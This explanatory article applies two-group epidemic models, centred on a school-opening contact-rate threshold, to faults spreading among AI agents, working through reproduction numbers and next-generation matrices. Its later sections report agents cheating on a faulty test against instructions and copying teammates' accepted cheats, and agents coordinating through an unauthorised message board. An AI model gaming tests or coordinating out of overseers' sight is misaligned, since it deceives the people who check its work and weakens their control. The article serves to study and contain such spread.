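# Contact-rate thresholds in two-group epidemic models and the spread of faults among AI agents

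## Epidemic models and populations of AI agents

Epidemic models describe how something that passes from one individual to another grows or dies out in a population. Epidemiologists built them for infectious disease, and researchers have begun to apply them to groups of AI agents. These agents are programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, uses tools such as a file system or a browser, and often reads what other agents have written. A false statement or a forbidden shortcut in one agent's output can turn up in the next agent's work, and from there in a third's. How often agents in a deployment read each other's output may matter only above some rate. A 2021 model of school opening during Covid-19 gives some reason to suspect such a threshold, since contact inside one group barely affected that epidemic until the contact rate passed a critical value. Whether the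 same holds for agents depends on how well they fit the assumptions behind such models.

### The one-population model

The usual starting point is the SIR model, a special case of a more general model that W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population into compartments, sets of individuals who share one status and whom the model treats as interchangeable. Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, gives the three: susceptible individuals, who are not yet infected; infected individuals, who can pass the infection on; and recovered individuals, who can neither catch it again nor spread it. The model tracks only the three head counts, S, I and Z. (The recovered usually get the letter R. Z leaves that letter free for the reproduction number.) With N for the size of the whole population, the counts change like this:

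dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dI/dt = βSI/N − γI,  dZ/dt = γI

The term βSI/N is the rate of new infections. Each infected individual transmits at rate β, and a fraction S/N of those transmissions reaches a susceptible individual. The recovery rate γ is the chance per unit of time that an infection ends, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average.

The transmission rate β is the product of the contact rate c, the number of meetings per unit of time, and the chance that a meeting with an infected individual passes the infection on. Saldaña and Velasco-Hernández (2021), in *Modeling the COVID-19 pandemic*, call this product the "effective contact rate", a misleading name because β can be low even when contact is frequent. For agents, a contact is an event in which one agent takes in something another agent produced. The chance of transmission is the adoption probability q, the chance that an agent exposed to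 the fault takes it up, so β = cq. An agent is infected while its current context or memory holds the fault and it can pass the fault on. It recovers when it corrects itself, someone else corrects it, or an operator resets it.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, S/N is close to 1, and the equation for the infected shrinks to

dI/dt = (β − γ)I = γ(R − 1)I, where R = β/γ = cq/γ

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects while nearly all others are clean. The number of infected agents grows exponentially if R is above 1 and shrinks exponentially if R is below 1. One infected agent leads to an average of R infections in the next generation and R² in the one after that, so the total, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + …. For R below 1, this sum is finite and equals 1/(1 − R). For R above 1, it has no limit, and growth stops only when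 susceptible agents run short. R = 1 is therefore the invasion threshold, the point above which a newly introduced fault can grow by contact alone.

In an example population of 1,000 agents, an infected agent stays infected for two hours on average (γ = 0.5 per hour), and one contact in ten leads to adoption (q = 0.1). The only parameter that varies is c, the number of agents that read an infected agent's output each hour.

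| Readers per hour (c) | R | Agents infected in total, counting the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | fewer than 2 on average |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 on average |
| 6 | 1.2 | about 310, if the outbreak takes hold |
| 8 | 1.6 | about 640, if the outbreak takes hold |

Going from two readers an hour to four adds about three infected agents, but going from four to six can add about three hundred. The rise is steep but begins below the threshold of R = 1. At R = 0.95, a single infected agent already leads to 20 infections on average, including itself.

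Real outbreaks also depend on chance, which the equations leave out. They begin with one or a few infected individuals, and as Brauer explains, the chain of infection may end early by luck even when R is above 1. With a constant recovery rate and one initial case, the probability of this is 1/R, or five in six at R = 1.2. A test run in which a planted fault died out is therefore poor evidence that a deployment is below the threshold.

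An agent that recovers by noticing its mistake may keep the correction in its context and resist the next exposure, but one that recovers by being reset has no such protection. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) assume no permanent immunity among agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, an epidemic account of agent failures from a Tencent laboratory. Epidemiologists call a model SIS when recovered individuals immediately become susceptible again. Its threshold is again R = 1, but above it the infection persists instead of burning out, and settles at a level where a share 1 − 1/R of the population is infected at any moment, about 17% for R = 1.2.

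In *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, van den Driessche and Watmough prove the threshold at R = 1 by assuming that a population free of disease stays free of it until someone introduces a case. AI agents violate this assumption because language models make mistakes unprompted and read bad web pages. New infections can arise without coming from another agent in the population, so a large deployment may never be entirely free of faults, whatever R is. When R is below 1, each of these new infections leads to 1/(1 − R) infections on average, including itself.

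### Mixing and groups

The product SI in the equations also depends on homogeneous mixing, the assumption that every member of a group is equally likely to meet every other. Saldaña and Velasco-Hernández consider this a very rough approximation, and Brauer uses the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 to show how far off it can be. Early estimates of R ran from 2.2 to 3.6. Growth at that pace would have meant at least 30,000 cases in China within four months, but health authorities reported fewer than 800. The estimates came from hospitals and crowded apartment complexes, and the average over the whole population may have been nearer 1.2 to 1.6. Someone who measures R in the busiest channel of an agent deployment could similarly overestimate it for the whole deployment.

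When homogeneous mixing does not hold across a population, modelers usually split it into subpopulations whose members mix with each other differently from how they mix with outsiders. Homogeneous mixing then has to hold only within each group. Long (1999) points out in *Subpopulations* that groups can also differ in the probability of transmission per contact, for example because of customs in preparing food. Among AI agents, differences in the underlying model or instructions could also affect this probability.

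With several groups, a single count of infections per infected agent is no longer enough, because the count depends on where the infected agent sits and whom it reaches. The next-generation matrix is a table of how many infections in each group one infected member of each group causes. Each entry is a transmission rate between two groups divided by the recovery rate of the group doing the infecting. Suppose a deployment consists of a team of coding agents and a team of reviewing agents:

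| | Caused by one infected coder | Caused by one infected reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| New infections among coders | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| New infections among reviewers | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The columns add up to 1.3 infections per infected coder and 0.9 per infected reviewer. Neither team could sustain the fault by itself, since 0.9 and 0.7 on the diagonal are both below 1. R for the whole population is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the factor of growth per generation once the split of infections between the teams has settled:

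R = ½ × [0.9 + 0.7 + √((0.9 − 0.7)² + 4 × 0.2 × 0.4)] = 1.1

Following the infections by hand confirms this. One infected coder leads to 1.3 infections in the next generation, then 1.53, 1.73 and 1.93, and the ratio between successive numbers falls towards 1.1. So the fault can invade the two teams together, although it would die out in either one alone. *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions* contains a matrix of this kind for people at low and high risk of transmission. Its column sums are the two groups' own reproduction numbers, and its eigenvalue is the reproduction number for the whole population.

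### How agents are connected today

Populations of AI agents can be large. OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But the number of agents is weak evidence of which ones read each other's output, and this varies considerably among current deployments.

The simplest arrangement is delegation, in which a main agent gives a subtask to a subagent and gets a result back. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already delegated this way when Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) appeared. In the basic form, a fault in one subagent's result can reach another subagent only through the main agent.

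Claude Code also has an experimental team mode, off by default, in which any teammate can message any other directly. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate has its own context, messages go into the recipient's mailbox file, and teammates normally pick up work from a shared task list. Any teammate can therefore expose any other to a fault without going through the lead.

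Agents that never exchange a message can still be in contact through shared files. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes Claude agents at the company that jointly maintain a codebase, each with its own task and schedule. The amount of contact depends on how the agents work. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of up to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a game in a shared repository. Agents running on the models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to files they had written themselves, while agents running on Sonnet 5 worked on each other's files more. An epidemic model would need different contact rates for these groups, even though all the agents had the same access to the repository.

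Open agent networks bring together agents that answer to many different people. One example is Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where only AI agents post. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, with activity spread very unevenly among them. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which uses data from the site's first post in January 2026 to the end of July, reports that unreciprocated exchanges dominate the comment network. Homogeneous mixing is therefore a poor assumption for such a network.

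Some connections between agents are accidental. Wu and colleagues examined public set-ups for testing agents and found that one tool's default settings put supposedly separate runs on a shared network, so data could travel between them. Such a path makes contact possible, but contact occurs only when an agent reads what came across.

### What spreads, and where it sits

The simplest thing that can spread among agents is a false claim. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. When that rate was higher, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The experiment measured the effect of false reports on the agent that received them, but it could not test whether errors spread further because there were no agents downstream.

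A faulty intermediate result, such as a wrong figure or a broken function, does most of its harm when other agents build on it without checking. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) treats such errors as an epidemic and examines when a network of a given size can be reliable and still keep their spread below the epidemic threshold.

Agents can also adopt one another's goals, which is one reading of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. There is good experimental evidence that they can also copy a forbidden shortcut. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone.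 In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat.

The 7% measures seeding, and the 94% is close to an adoption probability. The gap between them is the reason to study contact, because a model that seldom comes up with a bad idea may still copy one readily. Neither rate is fixed. When the team instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, spontaneous cheating rose to 33% before any agent had seen another's work. Claude Opus 5.5, shown the same kind of accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

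A fault can spread among agents without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The fault is in the context, the text an agent is currently working from, or in notes and memory files that it will read later. A developer who trained a new model on the output of infected agents might carry the fault into the weights, but that is a slower and different process. Wu and colleagues base their model on the fault being in the text rather than the weights, which means that one session of an AI model can be infected while another session of the same AI model is clean.

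Vaid's results fit that picture. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. A reset can therefore cure a single agent, as long as it does not open a file that still holds the fault.

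## The two-group model and its contact-rate threshold

The school-opening model first appeared in a preprint, *The effect of opening schools on the course of Covid-19* (2021), and then in a journal article, *A new threshold reveals the uncertainty about the effect of school opening* (Gandolfi, Aspri and colleagues, 2022). The work was prompted by conflicting studies of school closures. Some found that closing schools barely changed the number of Covid-19 cases and others found that it helped a great deal, sometimes even when they studied the same situation. Gandolfi, Aspri and colleagues saw the same inconsistency in their own simulations, where small changes to the parameters could make schools look harmless in one run and responsible for the epidemic in the next. They traced this to a threshold in the rate of transmission inside schools, above which schools drive the growth of the epidemic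 and below which lowering the rate further achieves little.

### From two groups to one reproduction number

Group 1 is the students and group 2 is everyone else, teachers included. S₁, I₁ and so on are fractions of the whole population, whose size is 1. The unit of time is the average length of an infection, about ten days, so the recovery rate is 1 in both groups. The rate at which group j infects group i is βᵢⱼ. With two groups, the SIR equations become

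dS₁/dt = −S₁(β₁₁I₁ + β₁₂I₂),  dI₁/dt = S₁(β₁₁I₁ + β₁₂I₂) − I₁

dS₂/dt = −S₂(β₂₁I₁ + β₂₂I₂),  dI₂/dt = S₂(β₂₁I₁ + β₂₂I₂) − I₂

and the recovered in each group increase at the rate Iᵢ.

As in the one-population model, holding S₁ and S₂ at their starting values gives linear equations for the early growth of the infected:

dI₁/dt = (a₁₁ − 1)I₁ + a₁₂I₂,  dI₂/dt = a₂₁I₁ + (a₂₂ − 1)I₂, where aᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼSᵢ(0)

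An infection lasts one unit of time, so aᵢⱼ is the number of people in group i whom one infected person in group j infects. The four values make up the next-generation matrix, A. The approximation suits Covid-19 reasonably well, because control measures kept the share of people infected at any one time low. Gandolfi and colleagues put the average peak in the most exposed countries at about 1% of the population.

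Once the split of infections between the groups has settled, both counts grow by the same factor λ in each generation:

a₁₁I₁ + a₁₂I₂ = λI₁,  a₂₁I₁ + a₂₂I₂ = λI₂

The first equation rearranges to (λ − a₁₁)I₁ = a₁₂I₂ and the second to (λ − a₂₂)I₂ = a₂₁I₁. Multiplying them together and cancelling I₁I₂ leaves

(λ − a₁₁)(λ − a₂₂) = a₁₂a₂₁

The larger solution of this quadratic is R, the largest eigenvalue of A:

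R = ½ × [a₁₁ + a₂₂ + √((a₁₁ − a₂₂)² + 4a₁₂a₂₁)]

The product form is easier to reason with. R is larger than both a₁₁ and a₂₂, and the product of its distances from them is fixed. If transmission in schools is weak, R is far from a₁₁, so it must be close to a₂₂, and it stays there even if a₁₁ changes quite a lot. This makes sense because schools can speed up the epidemic outside only through infections that come in, multiply among students and go back out. If few infections cross in either direction, and they multiply no faster inside than outside, this route adds little.

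How much R responds to transmission in schools is its slope in a₁₁:

dR/da₁₁ = ½ × [1 + (a₁₁ − a₂₂)/√((a₁₁ − a₂₂)² + 4a₁₂a₂₁)]

The slope is near 0 when a₁₁ is far below a₂₂, ½ when they are equal, and near 1 when a₁₁ is far above a₂₂. How gradually it changes depends on the coupling √(a₁₂a₂₁), which measures the strength of transmission between the two groups. As a₁₁ rises from twice the coupling below a₂₂ to twice the coupling above it, the slope increases from 0.15 to 0.85.

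In terms of the transmission rate, the midpoint is at

β₁₁ = β₂₂S₂(0)/S₁(0)

This is the crossover point, where transmission within a group overtakes transmission outside it as the driver of growth. If the chance of transmission per contact is fixed, β₁₁ is proportional to the contact rate in schools, so the crossover is also a threshold in the contact rate.

### The worked example

In Gandolfi and colleagues' example, students are a fifth of the population (S₁ = 0.2, S₂ = 0.8). The rate outside schools, β₂₂, is 2, and both cross rates are 0.5. That gives a₂₂ = 1.6, a₁₂ = 0.1 and a₂₁ = 0.4, so the coupling is 0.2 and the crossover is at β₁₁ = 8. This is four times β₂₂ because there are four times as many people outside schools as in them. At the crossover, an infected person in either group infects 1.6 others in the same group.

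The table shows results from the linear equations for values of β₁₁ from 0 (closed schools) to twice the crossover. The split between the groups comes from the first of the two rearranged equations, I₁/I₂ = a₁₂/(R − a₁₁). The last column gives the number of cases over 50 days, starting with three infected people per 100,000, all outside schools.

| β₁₁ | a₁₁ | R | Slope of R in a₁₁ | Students' share of the infected | Extra cases by day 50, compared with closed schools |
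|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.625 | 0.01 | 6% | none |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.647 | 0.05 | 11% | 11% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.800 | 0.50 | 33% | 63% |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.447 | 0.95 | 68% | about 610% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 3.225 | 0.99 | 80% | too many for the linear equations |

Raising β₁₁ from 0 (closed schools) to 4 shortens the epidemic's doubling time from 11.1 days to 10.7, while an equal increase from 8 to 12 shortens it from 8.7 days to 4.8.

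Gandolfi and colleagues also asked how high β₁₁ can be if opening schools may add at most 30% to the cases in those 50 days, and found a limit of 6.344. They solved the linear equations for the number of cases up to day 50, divided it by the number with schools closed, and found the β₁₁ at which this ratio reaches 1.3. The limit is well below the crossover at 8 but within the range from 6 to 10 where the slope is climbing. At 6.344 an infected student infects about 1.27 other students, so the schools could sustain an epidemic on their own, but opening them adds only 30% to the cases because the epidemic outside is growing even faster.

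The limit also depends on the outbreak running for 50 days before a lockdown. R is 1.694 at β₁₁ = 6.344 and 1.625 with schools closed, and this small difference compounds over time. If the outbreak ran for 100 days instead, keeping schools open at the same contact rate would add about 80% to the cases in the linear model.

It is less clear whether real schools were above or below the threshold. Gandolfi and colleagues set the cross rates at a quarter of β₂₂. This is cautious, since a Korean estimate from early in the pandemic was about a seventh, and weaker coupling would have made the threshold sharper. They took β₁₁ ≈ 6β₂₂ as a reference value from contact surveys made before the pandemic, and they remark that school transmission is almost irrelevant at that value. That contradicts their own formula, which puts the crossover at 4β₂₂ when students are a fifth of the population. Ordinary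 school contact, which is 12 in the example, would be above it, and schools would have needed distancing or smaller classes to reach the flat part of the curve.

### Three regimes, two kinds of threshold

The crossover at β₁₁ = 8 applies to a growing outbreak. Gandolfi and colleagues also found a threshold for a lockdown and another for a campaign that vaccinates only people outside schools. They describe all three as the same kind of transition, but the second and third have a different cause.

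| Regime | Threshold for β₁₁ | What happens there | Limit for 30% extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing outbreak | 8 | a₁₁ = a₂₂ | 6.344 |
| Lockdown | 4.763 | R = 1 for the whole population | 2.994 |
| Outside population vaccinated | 5.028 | a₁₁ = 1, the students' own reproduction number | 3.031 |

The lockdown in the example halves the outside rate to 1 and the cross rates to 0.25. With schools closed, R is then 0.81 and the epidemic dies out. The question becomes how many people it infects on the way. As in a single population, the total in the linear equations grows without limit as R approaches 1. The formula for the threshold is

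β₁₁ = 1/S₁ − β₁₂β₂₁S₂/(1 − β₂₂S₂)

Gandolfi and colleagues obtained the lockdown threshold as the value at which the denominator in their expression for total cases is zero. Multiplying the threshold equation through by S₁ gives (1 − a₁₁)(1 − a₂₂) = a₁₂a₂₁, which is the earlier product equation with λ = 1. The lockdown threshold is therefore the invasion threshold for the two groups together.

Under lockdown, a₁₁ equals a₂₂ at β₁₁ = 4, but R there is only 0.90, so the epidemic still shrinks. Total cases rise because R is approaching 1. Compared with closed schools, they have doubled by β₁₁ = 4 and more than quadrupled by 4.5. A school at β₁₁ = 6, which was safely below the threshold during the outbreak, would prevent the lockdown from working if it stayed open unchanged.

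In the third regime, the vaccination campaign reaches 60% coverage in about three months. A vaccinated person in the model keeps a tenth of the usual susceptibility. Gandolfi and colleagues found that a slightly slower campaign with perfect protection gives almost the same curve. This substitution simplifies the equations, and the outside group steadily loses its susceptibles. Eventually infections can no longer spread outside the schools, or come back into them after passing through the outside population. Only the students' own epidemic remains, with reproduction number β₁₁S₁, and it dies out only if β₁₁ is below 1/S₁.

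So protecting everyone else makes the requirement on schools stricter than it was in the outbreak. An infected student can infect only one other person at this threshold, compared with 1.6 at the outbreak's crossover. To stay within 30% extra cases, that number has to be about 0.6. Gandolfi and colleagues doubt that schools could keep transmission this low for more than brief periods, and they take the result as an argument for vaccinating children.

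The three figures are hard to use directly. The researchers concede that estimating a threshold for a real place would require more detailed models and other methods. It is easier to establish which kind of threshold applies, because that depends on whether the epidemic outside is growing. The comparison is with the outside group if the epidemic is growing and with 1 if it is shrinking.

### How much happens below the crossover

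Gandolfi and colleagues call the crossover a phase transition, the physicists' term for an abrupt change such as freezing, and compare it with the one at R = 1. The comparison overstates how abrupt the crossover is. With any coupling between the groups, the curve of R against a₁₁ is smooth. It has a corner only if a₁₂a₂₁ is zero, when R is the larger of a₁₁ and a₂₂ and the two groups are no longer parts of one epidemic. The epidemic also grows on both sides of the crossover, with R at 1.65 at a point below it and 2.45 at a point equally far above, whereas at the invasion threshold a newly introduced infection goes from dying out to growing.

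The paper's theorem about the slope is correct. In the band extending two couplings either side of a₂₂, the slope rises at least 4.8 times as much as it does over the whole range below the band. A second result shows that the extra infections schools cause above the band eventually exceed any multiple of those they cause below it. This does not help locate a threshold, because the faster-growing of two exponentials always eventually exceeds any multiple of the slower. The same would be true of any two different transmission rates, including two that are both below the crossover.

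Strong coupling between the groups removes the flat part, so the threshold appears only when contacts are mostly within groups. The band of two couplings starts above zero only if √(a₁₂a₂₁) is less than half of a₂₂, and in the example it is an eighth of a₂₂. If the cross rates were 2, the same as the rate outside school, the slope at β₁₁ = 0 would be 0.15 instead of 0.01, and every reduction in school transmission would have some effect on R. Gandolfi and colleagues leave large cross rates to future work.

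Even with weak coupling, a small effect on the total can hide a large effect on one group. At β₁₁ = 6.344, where total cases are 30% higher than with closed schools, the linear equations give 3.7 times as many cases among students and 15% more among everyone else. This happens because the denominator in the formula for the split, a₁₂/(R − a₁₁), shrinks as a₁₁ rises towards R, well before R itself starts to change. In this range, the school rate may be unimportant to a health ministry watching hospital admissions, but it would matter to students and their parents.

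Above the crossover, the linear equations err in the other direction because they assume that susceptibles never run short, and a small group with fast transmission quickly runs out of them. At β₁₁ = 16, an infected student initially infects 3.2 others. Once half of the students have caught the disease, that number falls to 1.6, and the disease no longer spreads faster in schools than outside them. Gandolfi and colleagues' argument depends on a lockdown starting before then.

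If no lockdown comes and the full equations run to the end, the threshold nearly disappears from the outcome:

| β₁₁ | Students ever infected | Everyone else ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 66% |
| 4 | 48% | 68% |
| 8 | 78% | 70% |
| 16 | 97% | 71% |

The share of students infected climbs most steeply below the crossover, where the contact rate supposedly has little effect. The share of other people infected hardly changes with the contact rate. The crossover separates slow growth from fast growth, which matters a great deal to anyone responding during the outbreak, but it is a poor guide to who will have been infected by the end.

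### The school studies

Gandolfi and colleagues looked for their threshold in earlier studies of school opening and reported signs of it in all of them. Three of these studies illustrate how they interpreted the evidence.

For Bogotá they used a simulation in which schools reopen to different percentages of their students. They saw an almost negligible effect up to 50% capacity and a substantial one above 75%. The final version of the simulation study, *Designing school reopening in the COVID-19 pre-vaccination period in Bogotá, Colombia* (España, Cucunubá and colleagues, 2022), reports simulated deaths from February to August 2021. There were 1,906 with all schools closed and 5,356 with all schools open at full capacity and no control measures. Opening only the secondary schools added over 400 deaths at 50% capacity and over 1,600 at 75%. The increase at 50% is more than a fifth of the total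 with schools closed, so it is not negligible, although deaths do rise faster at higher capacities. España and colleagues advised limiting secondary schools to 35% capacity.

The bend could also have a simpler cause. Halving capacity halves the number of students who attend, and it may also halve the number of classmates each one meets. Total contacts would then fall to a quarter, so deaths could rise steeply between 50% and 100% capacity even if they were proportional to contacts. The results by age fit the two-group model better. Children under six added fewer than 200 deaths even at full capacity, which España and colleagues attribute partly to the group's small size and limited contacts outside school.

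The Dutch case is the most informative because the study reports R directly. Rozhnova, van Dorp and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based evaluation of school- and non-school-related measures*, fitted a model with several age groups to hospital admissions and antibody surveys, then removed all school contacts from the model at two dates. This lowered R from 1.31 to 1.18 in August 2020, and from 1.00 to 0.84 in November, when bars, restaurants and theaters were closed.

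Closing schools had a similar effect on R in August and November, lowering it by 0.13 and 0.16 respectively, although Gandolfi and colleagues interpret school transmission as below the threshold in August and near it in November. In the worked example, closing schools exactly at the crossover lowers R by 10%, from 1.8 to 1.625, which is the same percentage as in the Netherlands in August. By that comparison, schools already mattered considerably in August. By November, measures outside schools had brought R down to 1, so a cut of about the same size was now enough to make a steady epidemic shrink. Rozhnova and colleagues also explain that the value of closing schools depends on how much further contacts elsewhere can fall.

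The third study, by Yuan and colleagues, modeled Toronto in the second half of 2020 and found that community spread determined the course of the outbreak and school reopening made little difference. Gandolfi and colleagues conclude that transmission outside schools must have been dominant. They infer this from the outcome because the study does not state the rates, so the Toronto result is consistent with the threshold but does not test it. Yuan and colleagues also found that brief school closures reduced infections when transmission at home was low. This fits the formula, in which the crossover falls as β₂₂ falls.

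Work on other countries mostly points to the invasion threshold. *Modelling suggests limited change in the reproduction number from reopening Norwegian kindergartens* shows four simulations of Oslo with different transmission rates. In three, R stays below 1 after schools open, and opening has little effect. In the fourth, opening raises R from below 1 to above it, and a second wave follows. *The impact of reopening schools on SARS-CoV-2 transmission in England*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, estimated that a full reopening during the lockdown of early 2021 would raise R from 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.5. Both results resemble the lockdown regime, where the critical value is R = 1. Neither provides much evidence on whether a₁₁ = a₂₂ is a special point in a growing outbreak.

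These results all come from models with separate groups, which tend to behave alike, so their agreement is limited evidence about real epidemics. *Shut and re-open* (Stage, Shingleton and colleagues, 2021) used observed hospital admissions and confirmed cases from Denmark, Norway, Sweden and German states. It found that growth slowed about seven days after schools closed, and that limited attendance, such as older students coming in for exams, had no significant effect on transmission in the community. This pattern is consistent with a response to contact that is flat at first and then steep, but also with a linear response if the effect of limited attendance was too small to detect. Case data may also fail to show which side of the crossover an epidemic is on, since Gandolfi and colleagues constructed two artificial epidemics on opposite sides with almost indistinguishable case curves.

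The studies therefore support the general claim that the effect of contact in one group depends on conditions outside it. They also provide good support for a threshold at R = 1. The evidence for the crossover itself comes only from the algebra.

### When contacts inside replace contacts outside

In the school model, β₁₁ rises while every other rate stays put. Students who meet more classmates see just as many people outside school as before. Often this is unrealistic, because time and attention are limited and more contact within a group means less contact beyond it. Epidemiologists have a standard way to describe the second situation. Jacquez, Simon and colleagues (1988), in *Modeling and Analyzing HIV Transmission*, divided a population of homosexual men into groups by sexual activity and introduced what they called preferred mixing. Each group i reserves a fraction ρᵢ of its contacts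 for its own members. The remaining contacts go into a common pool, where partners meet at random. If fⱼ is group j's share of the pool, the contacts of group i divide up like this:

share within group i = ρᵢ + (1 − ρᵢ)fᵢ,  share with group j = (1 − ρᵢ)fⱼ

People mix in proportion to how active each group is when every ρᵢ is 0, and the groups are isolated when every ρᵢ is 1. The scheme also keeps the number of contacts that group i has with group j equal to the number that j has with i, which must hold for a disease passed on in meetings between two people.

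Jacquez and colleagues found that the threshold depends heavily on how the groups mix. If the groups are isolated, each has its own threshold, and an infection can persist in one while it dies out in another. Under proportional mixing, the whole population has a single threshold, which depends on an average contact rate that gives more weight to more active groups.

To see how much the reserved fraction matters, suppose a fifth of the population is more active than the rest, so that an infected member of this group infects 3 people in all and an infected member of the larger group infects 1. These totals stay fixed, and only the choice of partners changes.

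| Fraction of contacts reserved (ρ, the same in both groups) | R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 |
| 0.9 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3.00 |

R rises by more than half, and does so from the start, although nobody has more contacts. The rise occurs because a growing share of the active group's infections are in people who will each infect 3 others. If the small group is the less active one, with 0.8 infections per infected member against 1.6 in the rest of the population, complete isolation raises R only from 1.51 to 1.6. A version of the crossover therefore still holds, since a group's internal mixing has a large effect on R only if the group is more active than the rest of the population.

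Some groups can be better off even when R for the population rises. In the first example, infections in the larger group stop growing when the groups separate completely. Jacquez and colleagues derived similar effects for the long-run level of infection. When a group with lower than average activity reserves more contacts for itself, its infected fraction falls because it has fewer contacts with groups where infection is common. When a large and heavily infected group does the same, the infected fraction in other groups can fall. In the school model, more contact inside the group never helps anyone, because it leaves contact across the boundary unchanged.

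Lomas, Chambers and colleagues use the same blend of proportional and segregated mixing in *A method for including additional socio-demographic factors in social contact matrices* (2026), for cases where surveys have not recorded who meets whom. They take an existing table of contacts between age groups and split it by a second characteristic, using each group's size, its relative contact rate and how much its members keep to their own group. In a simulation for New Zealand, they divided the population by ethnicity and set illustrative contact rates at twice the European rate for Māori and three times the European rate for Pacific people. R rose, but total infections fell by about 2% of the population, or roughly 100,000 people. One reason is saturation, which also limits the school model. Many younger people were already catching the disease, so extra contact in the younger, more active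 groups caused fewer additional infections than reduced contact elsewhere prevented.

Lomas and colleagues also found that changes in contact rates and mixing affect the smaller groups most. When one group is much larger than the other, the degree of separation can have little effect on the epidemic's overall size, and different combinations of contact rate and separation can fit the same infection totals about equally well. Infection totals alone are therefore not enough to infer how much of the contact took place inside each group.

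## Putting AI agents into the model

In the school model, infections pass between students and everyone else. For AI agents, the students correspond to a set of agents that read each other's output, and everyone else corresponds to the other material those agents take in, such as users' messages, web pages and the output of other systems. Some of the model's quantities carry over to AI agents better than others.

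| School model | AI agents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Agent in a set whose members read each other's output | Good |
| Contact | One agent takes in something another produced | Good, but it runs one way |
| Chance of transmission per contact | Adoption probability, q | Loose, because it varies from message to message |
| End of an infection | Self-correction, outside correction or a reset | Exact for R, loose for what comes afterwards |
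| Everyone outside school | Users, web content, other systems | Loose, because much of it cannot catch anything |
| No counterpart | Seeding by spontaneous errors | Missing from the school model |

The reproduction number applies to AI agents without any change because it only counts the new cases caused by one case, regardless of what the fault is or how it travels. The model also handles one-way contact, such as a summarizing agent that reads fifty others while none of them reads it, because the next-generation matrix has separate entries for the two directions.

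Recovery also fits well for calculating R, which depends only on how many agents take in an infected agent's output before its infection ends. The equations assume that the chance of recovery is the same at every moment, which is doubtful for agents that an operator resets whenever a task finishes. The timing of recovery affects how fast an outbreak grows and how often it dies out by chance, but it does not change the threshold.

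The outside population is the part of the model that corresponds least closely to anything in an AI deployment. A user who picks up an agent's false claim and repeats it to colleagues is much like an infected adult in the school model. A static web page can expose agents to a fault for years but never catches one from them. Which threshold applies to a deployment depends largely on whether agents can pass faults back to the outside sources that expose them.

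### The Tencent model

Wu and colleagues apply an epidemic model to unsafe behavior, treating each active session of an agent as one individual. They add an exposed state between susceptible and infected. A session becomes exposed when it takes in an unsafe fragment from another session, and infected only when it acts on the fragment or passes on a harmful continuation. It counts as recovered when it is corrected, reset or quarantined. A session can also go directly from susceptible to infected without taking in a fragment, through a spontaneous deviation that the researchers call accidental mutation.

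If each decision carries a probability p of such a deviation, and a deployment makes M independent decisions, the chance of at least one seed is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

With p at one in 10,000 (a value chosen for illustration), 10,000 decisions give a 63% chance of a seed and 50,000 give more than 99%. A deployment of any size should therefore expect seeds, and the next-generation matrix K describes what follows from one:

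K_ba = (λ_ab / γ_a) × q̄_ab

Here λ_ab is the rate at which one infected session of type a sends material to sessions of type b, γ_a is the rate at which type a recovers, and q̄_ab is the adoption probability averaged over the kinds of fragment that session sends. R is the largest eigenvalue of K. If all sessions are alike, R = dq, where d = λ/γ is the number of recipients an infected session reaches before it recovers. This is the earlier formula cq/γ with the contact and recovery rates combined into d.

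K does not depend on the probability p, so training that makes agents deviate half as often would halve the number of outbreaks but leave the size of each one unchanged. To make outbreaks smaller, an operator has to lower contact or adoption, or speed up recovery.

When R is below 1, the matrix also gives the expected size of a cascade. The generations add up as they did for a single population, with K in the place of R:

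I + K + K² + … = (I − K)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the first case. Adding up a column of the result gives the total number of infections that start from one case of that type. The earlier team of coding and reviewing agents had R = 1.1, too high for this formula. If both teams read half as much, every entry of their matrix halves and R falls to 0.55:

| | Caused by one infected coder | Caused by one infected reviewer |
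|---|---|---|
| New infections among coders | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| New infections among reviewers | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The columns of (I − K)⁻¹ then add up to 2.5 for a first case among the coders and 1.9 for one among the reviewers. The one-population formula, 1/(1 − R), gives 2.2 for both. So R determines the threshold, but the size of a small cascade also depends on which group it starts in.
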